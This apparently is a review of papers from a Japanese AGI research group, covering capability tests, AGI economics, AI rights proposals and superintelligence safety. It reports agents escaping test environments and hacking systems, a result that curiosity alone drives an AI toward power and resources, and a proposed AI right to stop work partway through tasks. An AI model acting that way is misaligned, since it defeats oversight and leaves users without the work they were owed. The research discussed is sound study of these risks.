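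Fluid intelligence is harder to judge. A proof that mathematicians had sought for over 160 years is a new solution to an abstract problem. But Arakawa argued in a companion article that a system trained on many similar problems relies on "crystallized" intelligence, or acquired knowledge, and Claude had learned a great deal of mathematics. A strict test needs puzzles unlike anything in the training data. That standard is hard to meet. In 2023 Arakawa built an agent for a task in which one sees a sample, waits and then picks the match. It usually solved the simplest version, but only after hundreds of attempts, whereas people need a few examples.

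Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so AI can cope with at least some unpredictable real-world surroundings. But driving does not involve handling objects, which the coffee test largely consists of. At the August 2019 meeting, the roboticist Shuuji Kajita stressed that AI researchers underestimate how difficult handling objects is.

Evidence on the social intelligence of language models is mixed. Stanford University (2025) described a test of 24 models with 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief. The models often failed to recognise that a person held a false belief. Nature Asia reported that, when a statement began with "I believe that", the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. However, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, a later study of nine models and 18 ways of expressing a belief, found that the weakness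 shrank or vanished with some wordings. The models tended to check whether a claim was true when the question was about whether the person believed it. When the researchers told them not to, accuracy on false claims rose from 51% to 88%, so the models evidently had much of the ability but had misread the task.

Arakawa thought fluent language use would require both rules and lived experience. Language models are now fluent, but they don't acquire language as infants do, because they learn from far more text than any child hears. Arakawa has continued to work on how infants acquire language. An agent described in JSAI's December 2025 issue receives simple visual input of one or two figures moving on a screen, along with a text commentary describing them, and learns to produce such descriptions itself. Its situation is much closer to a child's, although its world is much smaller.

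The list also left out long-term memory, the worst gap in the CHC-based scores of 2025.

### Small tests of language models

Soon after the workshop, the group's members began running their own tests of language models. In JSAI's *The 24th SIG-AGI* (2023), Motohiro Okaya reported that GPT-4 got every three-digit addition right but only 60% of ten-digit ones. Prompting it to add step by step did not help. Okaya suggested that the model could not extract what different cases of addition have in common, which restates Arakawa's argument about rules.

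The two figures fit that explanation. If GPT-4 had followed the right procedure but made random errors, its 60% score on ten-digit sums would imply about 95% accuracy per digit. It would then have got only about 86% of the three-digit sums right. It did better than that, perhaps because short sums are common in its training data. But long numbers may also be hard for other reasons, such as the way a model splits them into pieces. The score is now out of date as a measure of AI.

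In March 2024 Rzepka, Dudzic and colleagues presented a much larger resource, a set of more than 8,000 short stories in Japanese, written by hand. Crowd workers wrote alternative endings that were plausible but slightly less likely than the originals. This makes the choice harder than in comparable English tests, which usually pair a right ending with a wrong one. The researchers also altered stories automatically by swapping nouns or substituting antonyms. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 recognised sentences with swapped nouns with 94% accuracy without being given any examples, while open Japanese models did poorly. In the same JSAI issue, Takeshita, Shinto and colleagues presented a Japanese question set for measuring bias against nonhuman animals and found such bias in some of the models.

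Two papers from 2024 dealt with users who are mistaken. For example, a user might ask an assistant for a wake-up call at seven to catch a train at eight, when the train actually leaves at half past seven. If the assistant simply obeys, the user will miss the train. In *Effectiveness of LLM Agents Based on User False Belief Correction*, Wang, Ashihara and colleagues (2024) had a language model first estimate the user's beliefs, desires and intentions. The model met the user's actual desire in all 14 cases with this step, and in 8 of them without it.

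In December the team tested whether a model would spot a false belief without being told of one. *Cognitive Stance for False-belief in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ashihara and colleagues, 2024) used 14 situations and a prompt that prepared the model for the possibility of a false belief. Only the models given this prompt from the start spotted every false belief. Giving a similar prompt after a model had missed one did not always work.

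The fourteen cases suggest that the first method helps. All six differences went the same way, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the method made no difference. But fourteen cases are too few to show that the method is reliable, since one that fails in one case out of six would still have about an 8% chance of a perfect score. A more basic problem is that every situation in the second experiment contained a false belief, so a model that always suspected a mistake would also have scored 14 out of 14.

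The code-review study by Takahara, Okada and Ijuin, from August 2026, is the most carefully designed of these tests. They ranked the results with a score that gives finding defects four times the weight of avoiding false alarms, because they considered a missed defect worse. Suppose one reviewer finds 9 of 10 defects but also raises 9 false alarms, and another finds 5 and raises none. The first scores 0.78 and the second 0.56, although an evenly weighted score would put the second slightly ahead. This weighting may favour pooling several runs, the method that ranked first for 8 of the 12 models, because extra runs tend to find extra defects.

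They also compared costs, according to the JSAI abstract. For 9 of the 12 models, another option was better value in every set-up. Above one cent per item, pooled runs of cheap models beat single runs of expensive ones, and above five cents, spending more brought little improvement.

With 30 items, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, so the study cannot distinguish models with similar scores. The evidence for pooling's advantage is stronger. Among the four methods, pooling came first for more models than the roughly 3 in 12 expected by chance, and it came first in each of the four projects. All the models reviewed the same items, so their results are not independent, but other researchers found a similar advantage with 1,000 real code changes. It is less clear whether the finding applies to reviews that go back and forth between people.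 *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) introduced a test of such reviews with 2,269 tasks in five programming languages.

Tests that can supply new items are the most likely to remain useful after the current models are replaced. Anyone can generate new addition problems of any length, and the number of digits provides the scale of difficulty that Hernández-Orallo asked for. Programmers fix new bugs every day, so the code-review test can be given new items too. The Japanese stories remain useful for comparing models, but once a developer trains on them, a high score may only reflect memorization. Wang and colleagues' test would need many more situations, including some in which the user is right.

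## What have the papers said about safety, AI rights and society?

Papers about the consequences of AGI were common at the first meeting, almost vanished for several years and have since returned in larger numbers. The table covers 15 of the group's 33 meetings. A paper counts if its main subject is risk, alignment, rights, law or economic effects.

| Period | Meetings | Papers | Papers on these subjects |
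|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1st | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| 2016–2020 | 3rd, 6th, 7th, 12th–14th | 53 | 2 (4%) |
| 2023–2026 | 23rd, 24th, 26th–29th, 31st, 33rd | 60 | 22 (37%) |

The drop came quickly, as none of the five papers in JSAI's *The 3rd SIG-AGI* (2016) qualifies. The count excludes eight borderline papers. In JSAI's *The 6th SIG-AGI* (2017), Iwami and colleagues proposed a blockchain-based organisation to speed up AGI research. A paper in JSAI's *The 7th SIG-AGI* (2017) discusses conditions for intelligence, ethics and safety, starting from the foundations of mathematics. The other six are recent; two concern bias in language models, and the rest concern AGI timelines, self-improving AI, normativity and the misreading of AI output. Including all eight would give 4 of the 53 earlier papers and 28 of the 60 recent ones, so the share rises either way.

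The table leaves out every meeting of 2021 and 2022. It also leaves out the August 2025 meeting, whose special theme was machine ethics, so the actual recent share may be higher.

Yoshinori Okamoto, the patent attorney, is first author of eight of the 22 recent papers on these topics, and Hiroshi Yamakawa is first author of six. Without those 14, the share would be 8 of 46, or 17%, still well above the level of 2016 to 2020.

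### An economy without workers

The four papers of 2015 were mostly about jobs and institutions. Sakurai (2015), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Social Design*, expected machines to win any race against human workers and wanted AGI researchers and social scientists to redesign society together. Ema (2015), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, recommended involving other groups early and discussing risks with the public before a crisis. Kurita (2015) reviewed whether AGI can be patented.

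The most precise of the four came from the economist Tomohiro Inoue (2015), in *The Second Great Divergence*, who compared two kinds of economy. In a standard textbook model, the Cobb-Douglas model, output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

If α is one third, workers receive two thirds of all income. Doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%, because there are too few people to work with them. If AGI can replace human labour perfectly, machines can supply the work as well, and the formula becomes:

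Y = A · K

Doubling the machines now doubles output. If machines worth 100 produce 40 a year, people invest a quarter of that, and machines worth 5 wear out, the stock of machines grows by 5%. If better technology then doubles what the same machines produce, investment doubles to 20 and the stock grows by 15%. Growth keeps accelerating as technology improves. Nobody can earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, so employment and labour's share of income both fall towards zero. Inoue proposed a basic income for people who own no capital.

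In another version of *The Second Great Divergence*, Inoue predicted that economies with AGI would pull away from the rest in the first half of this century, as industrialising countries once did. The argument's weak point is its assumption that AGI can perfectly replace human workers. If even one essential task still needs a person, that task limits output, and the wage for it may rise instead of falling.

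The two papers from 2019 were more hopeful. According to JSAI, Shimomura proposed using AI to maintain production while Japan's population shrinks. Nakano (2019) argued in *Society5.0 の歴史的な意義について 自律型汎用人工知能の役割* that AGI's products should belong to everyone because AGI is built from knowledge that humanity accumulated together. Nakano imagined a communist economy run on AGI, which would pay everyone a "social income", alongside a capitalist economy run on human activity.

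*How will artificial general intelligence change the economy?* (Inoue, 2025) returned to the subject and added general-purpose robots, which would replace manual workers just as AGI would replace office workers. Inoue now also wanted Japan to put public money into developing AGI. In December 2025, Inoue defended that proposal against the objection that Japan could grow just as fast with imported AGI and had little chance of winning the race to build its own. According to JSAI's summary, Inoue replied that countries dependent on imports could stagnate or decline, so Japan needs a "sovereign AGI".

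The 2015 model shows why this might happen. If nearly all income goes to the owners of machines, a country that rents its machines from abroad sends most of its income abroad. Japan could keep some of that income by buying shares in foreign AGI companies, so the case for building AGI at home has to rest on the danger that a foreign supplier might raise its prices or cut Japan off.

### Payment for data and rights for machines

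In JSAI's *The 23rd SIG-AGI* (2023), Okamoto also proposed new kinds of income, one for each of two bottlenecks that Okamoto said hold back AGI, a data bottleneck and a social one. The "Secret Ramen Problem" illustrates the first. Presumably, a cook has no reason to give a secret recipe to a machine that could then compete with the shop. "Data Income" would pay people for such data, and "Cooperation Income" would address the social bottleneck, which seems to be people's unwillingness to go along with AGI. Unlike a basic income, payment for data would do little for people who have no new knowledge to offer.

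According to JSAI, by August 2024 Okamoto and Yamakawa had suggested a second purpose for Data Income, which was to collect data on social norms for aligning AI. A country's voters would certify the datasets that researchers and companies make. This would give alignment a democratic basis, but a vote would certify the majority's norms, which minorities have the most reason to fear.

Okamoto had raised a similar concern five months earlier with the "Optimization Prohibition Theorem", a warning against aligning AI by having it optimise. According to the JSAI abstract, Okamoto proves the theorem "under certain assumptions", and the result depends on them. Suppose a policy gives 100 people a benefit of 1 each and takes away one person's freedom of religion, which counts as a loss of 50. A machine that maximises the total will choose the policy, because the total rises by 50. If a right is by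 definition something that nobody may trade away, such a machine violates rights. But a machine that maximises the total only among policies that respect everyone's rights would reject this policy, and it is also an optimiser. A proof against all optimisation must therefore rest on assumptions that exclude such limits, and critics would dispute those assumptions.

The same test applies to a second theorem, on the necessity of AI rights, in JSAI's *The 28th SIG-AGI* (2024). Facts about machines alone cannot establish what people owe them, so the proof needs at least one moral assumption, for example that any being that can suffer deserves protection. If "necessary" instead means necessary for peace between people and AI, the proof needs the premise that an AGI without rights would cause trouble, which is a prediction and needs evidence.

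In August 2023 Okamoto described one type of AGI as a combination of a world model, a problem-solving engine and an evaluation function, which judges how good a situation is. JSAI lists three basic rights for it: to stay in a state that does not distinguish subject from object, to stop evaluating and to stop solving problems. These read like a description of meditation, and Okamoto later named an architecture for AI wellbeing "Fudoshin", a Japanese term for an unshakeable mind. The rights would also be awkward for users, since the machine might stop working partway through a task.

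Okamoto's December 2025 proposal connects these ideas through two certificates for AI systems, one for following social norms, based on data collected through Data Income, and another for keeping the AI itself in a sound state. Certified systems would receive rights that let them prevent illegal acts by uncertified ones. In August 2026, Okamoto combined this proposal with Inoue's theme and proposed certified sovereign AI as an answer to the social bottleneck.

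Under this plan some AI systems would in effect police others, so a mistaken certificate could do great harm. The plan is also hard to reconcile with Okamoto's statement in March 2025 that AI rights are primarily for the AI's own benefit. If so, an AI that can suffer needs them even if it hasn't passed a test of good behaviour.

### From survival to "positive difference"

Yamakawa's papers start from the possibility that people will be unable to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Yamakawa first asked how long such an AI would need people. In August 2023 Yamakawa listed 21 technical problems that an AI would have to solve to survive in the physical world by itself, and asked ChatGPT how hard each one was. The answers suggested that the hardware problems could take an AI more than 100 years alone, but much less with human help. Yamakawa called the estimates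 provisional. They are best read as a summary of common opinion up to September 2021, when the model's training data ended.

If an AI eventually became independent, people's welfare would depend on its values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee kindness. In March 2024 Yamakawa nevertheless called it realistic that a superintelligence would develop "universal altruism", meaning concern for all sentient beings whether or not they are useful to it. It might do so because it has to survive in a society, or because it explores values for itself. The first reason seems too weak, because the need to survive among others gives an AI reason to treat useful partners well, but universal altruism is supposed to protect those who are no longer useful.

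Later that year Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto proposed a research field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis. It would study how a superintelligence might behave, how people could guide it and how they could enhance themselves. The aim was for humans to survive even if they could not control the superintelligence. According to JSAI, Yamakawa argued in March 2025 that people should act on the assumption that AI can converge on benevolent values, because human efforts are futile if it never can.

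The "positive difference" argument of August 2026 generalizes this reasoning. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its severity, as Seth Baum explained in a 2021 invited talk to the group (listed by SIG-AGI, 2021). Yamakawa objects that nobody can calculate the probability that a decision about superintelligence will save or doom humanity, and proposes looking for actions that do no harm in any of the futures under consideration and help in at least one.

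| Future | Effect of the action | Optimist's odds | Pessimist's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is friendly whatever people do | 0 | 98% | 10% |
| AI is hostile whatever people do | 0 | 1% | 70% |
| People's efforts decide the outcome | +10 | 1% | 20% |
| **Expected effect** | | **+0.1** | **+2** |

The optimist and the pessimist should both support the action, even though they disagree about almost everything. Its expected effect is the sum of each future's probability times the effect in that future. None of these terms is negative, so the sum is positive as long as everyone gives the third future some probability above zero.

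Real actions have downsides, however. Even an action that costs no money takes time that people could have spent on a better one. If this action makes every future worse by 0.2, its effects become −0.2, −0.2 and +9.8. The expected effect is now 10p − 0.2, where p is the probability of the third future, so the action is worthwhile only if p is above 2%. The optimist should now oppose it, and people again have to debate probabilities, which the argument was meant to avoid.

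Leaving a future off the list can be a bigger problem. Suppose research on guiding AI could also help someone build a dangerous system sooner, with an effect of −50. A 1% chance of that would cancel out a 5% chance of the benefit. Nobody can show that a list of futures for superintelligence is complete, so it is doubtful that any real action strictly meets the condition.

According to JSAI, Yamakawa sets five conditions for using the argument and three safeguards against abusing it, then judges six actions in AI safety and coexistence. A looser version of the argument would still be useful. A precaution that costs 0.001 and could bring a benefit of 10 is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds one in 10,000, and people with very different views may agree that it does.

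### Curiosity and power

Yamakawa's second route to altruism relies on an AI that explores freely. In March 2025, Koichi Takahashi and Yusuke Hayashi presented a result suggesting that free exploration may be less safe than it seems. Researchers had mostly explained power-seeking by saying that an AI gathers resources because they help with almost any goal. Takahashi and Hayashi found that curiosity alone could lead to the same behaviour.

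One paper on Self-AIXI, a variant of the ideal agent AIXI, showed that a term in its mathematics matches a quantity called variational empowerment. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action affects what it senses next. In a room with eight buttons that do nothing, the agent has an empowerment of 0 bits. If each button lights a different lamp, the agent can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes, which is 3 bits. An agent that values empowerment will prefer the room with working buttons even if nobody rewards it for lighting lamps. On a larger scale, an AI devoted purely to science might collect laboratories, money and authority because they allow more experiments.

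The proof concerns an ideal agent that no one can build, and empowerment is a much narrower idea than political power. A curious machine could also increase its empowerment harmlessly by learning to use the equipment it already has. Still, the result weakens the assumption that an AI whose only goal is to find the truth would leave people alone.

### The panel on emergent machine ethics

The group held a panel on emergent machine ethics on 1 August 2025, at its 30th meeting in Sapporo. This is the study of how AI systems might form ethical views of their own. Yamakawa moderated the panel and wrote the account of it published by SIG-AGI (2025).

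Yamakawa argued that people can control AI from above only to a limited extent and that society should prepare early to live alongside it. Taichiro Endo of Tokyo Gakugei University described one attempt at such preparation, which treats a language model's moral development somewhat like a growing adult's. The model reflects on dilemmas and should gradually reach a stage at which it values diversity. It had made progress but had not yet reached that stage. A model may also learn to give mature answers without acting on them.

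One of the dilemmas was the classic case of a man who steals a drug to save his dying wife. Yamakawa pointed out that if the wife were an AI, someone might be able to switch her off and restart her later. Human ethics is based on the assumptions that death is final and that each person exists only once, and neither is true of software. Yamakawa suggested that a hundred copies of an AI might have to count as one unit.

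Naoto Iwahashi of Okayama Prefectural University, the invited speaker, saw AI as a tool and thought it unlikely to threaten humanity seriously for "at least the next few decades". Iwahashi said that language models had advanced more slowly than expected, that general-purpose robots did not exist, and that research on cooperation had made no major progress since 2019. Iwahashi preferred to work on extending human abilities, for example by helping elderly drivers avoid accidents while letting them still feel in charge, and also said that people should design an AI's motives carefully and not let it create its own. Yamakawa replied that some motives might arise anyway, since even a robot fetching coffee has to keep itself running to finish the job.

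Yamakawa and Iwahashi disagreed less than their positions suggest. Yamakawa agreed that technical barriers remained and thought they left time to prepare, and Iwahashi accepted that more advanced AI could become more dangerous. The J-STAGE record for the panel paper, *SIG-AGI 30th Panel Discussion* (Yamakawa, Ichise and colleagues, 2025), does not list Iwahashi as an author.

AI has since progressed faster than Iwahashi expected. Endo had also said that AI agents were unreliable even in simple operations. Less than a year later, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) described how one engineer supervising Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days. Reuters (December 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. These incidents did not come close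 to threatening humanity, but they make it hard to count on a safe period of several decades.

### Staying in the circle, and who defines "general"

Endo and Hayashi also co-wrote an August 2026 paper led by Shota Arimichi. Twentieth-century moral philosophers asked which beings people should include in the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count. Arimichi and colleagues ask how humanity can remain in that circle once AI societies decide who belongs to it.

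Their argument uses collective predictive coding, a theory in which the members of a group build shared knowledge by jointly predicting what they observe. They conclude that such a group tends to marginalize unpredictable contributors. As an invented example, suppose a group of nine AIs and one person weights each member by reliability. If the person's errors have nine times the variance of an AI's, the person gets about 1% of the total weight instead of the 10% that equal weighting would give.

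Arimichi and colleagues argue that controls added from outside cannot make up for this pressure. They propose an extra layer of protection, with a basis for trust and ethical dispositions that develop within the AI systems. They also want to keep several different AI societies, because converging on one early and irreversibly would leave no alternative if it went wrong.

The argument explains how people could lose influence over what a group of AIs believes. It is less convincing about moral standing, since people routinely protect infants and animals whose judgement they would never rely on. The conclusion about moral standing depends on whether AI societies would also protect those whose judgement they do not rely on, which the theory alone cannot establish.

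At the same meeting, Misaki Inoue surveyed how Japanese legal scholars treat the European Union's definition of general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act defines it partly by "significant generality". Many readers take this phrase to mean something close to AGI, although the Act doesn't explicitly link it to technical definitions of AGI. European scholars dispute how to apply the phrase, but Inoue found that Japanese scholars overwhelmingly explain or apply the definition and rarely question it.

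Inoue attributes this partly to Japan's own approach to regulation and partly to the "Brussels effect", in which companies elsewhere follow EU rules to sell in Europe. That seems plausible, since a lawyer advising an exporter needs to know what a rule requires, not whether it is well designed. Inoue acknowledges that an absence is hard to demonstrate, because a few critical articles missed by the search could change the conclusion.
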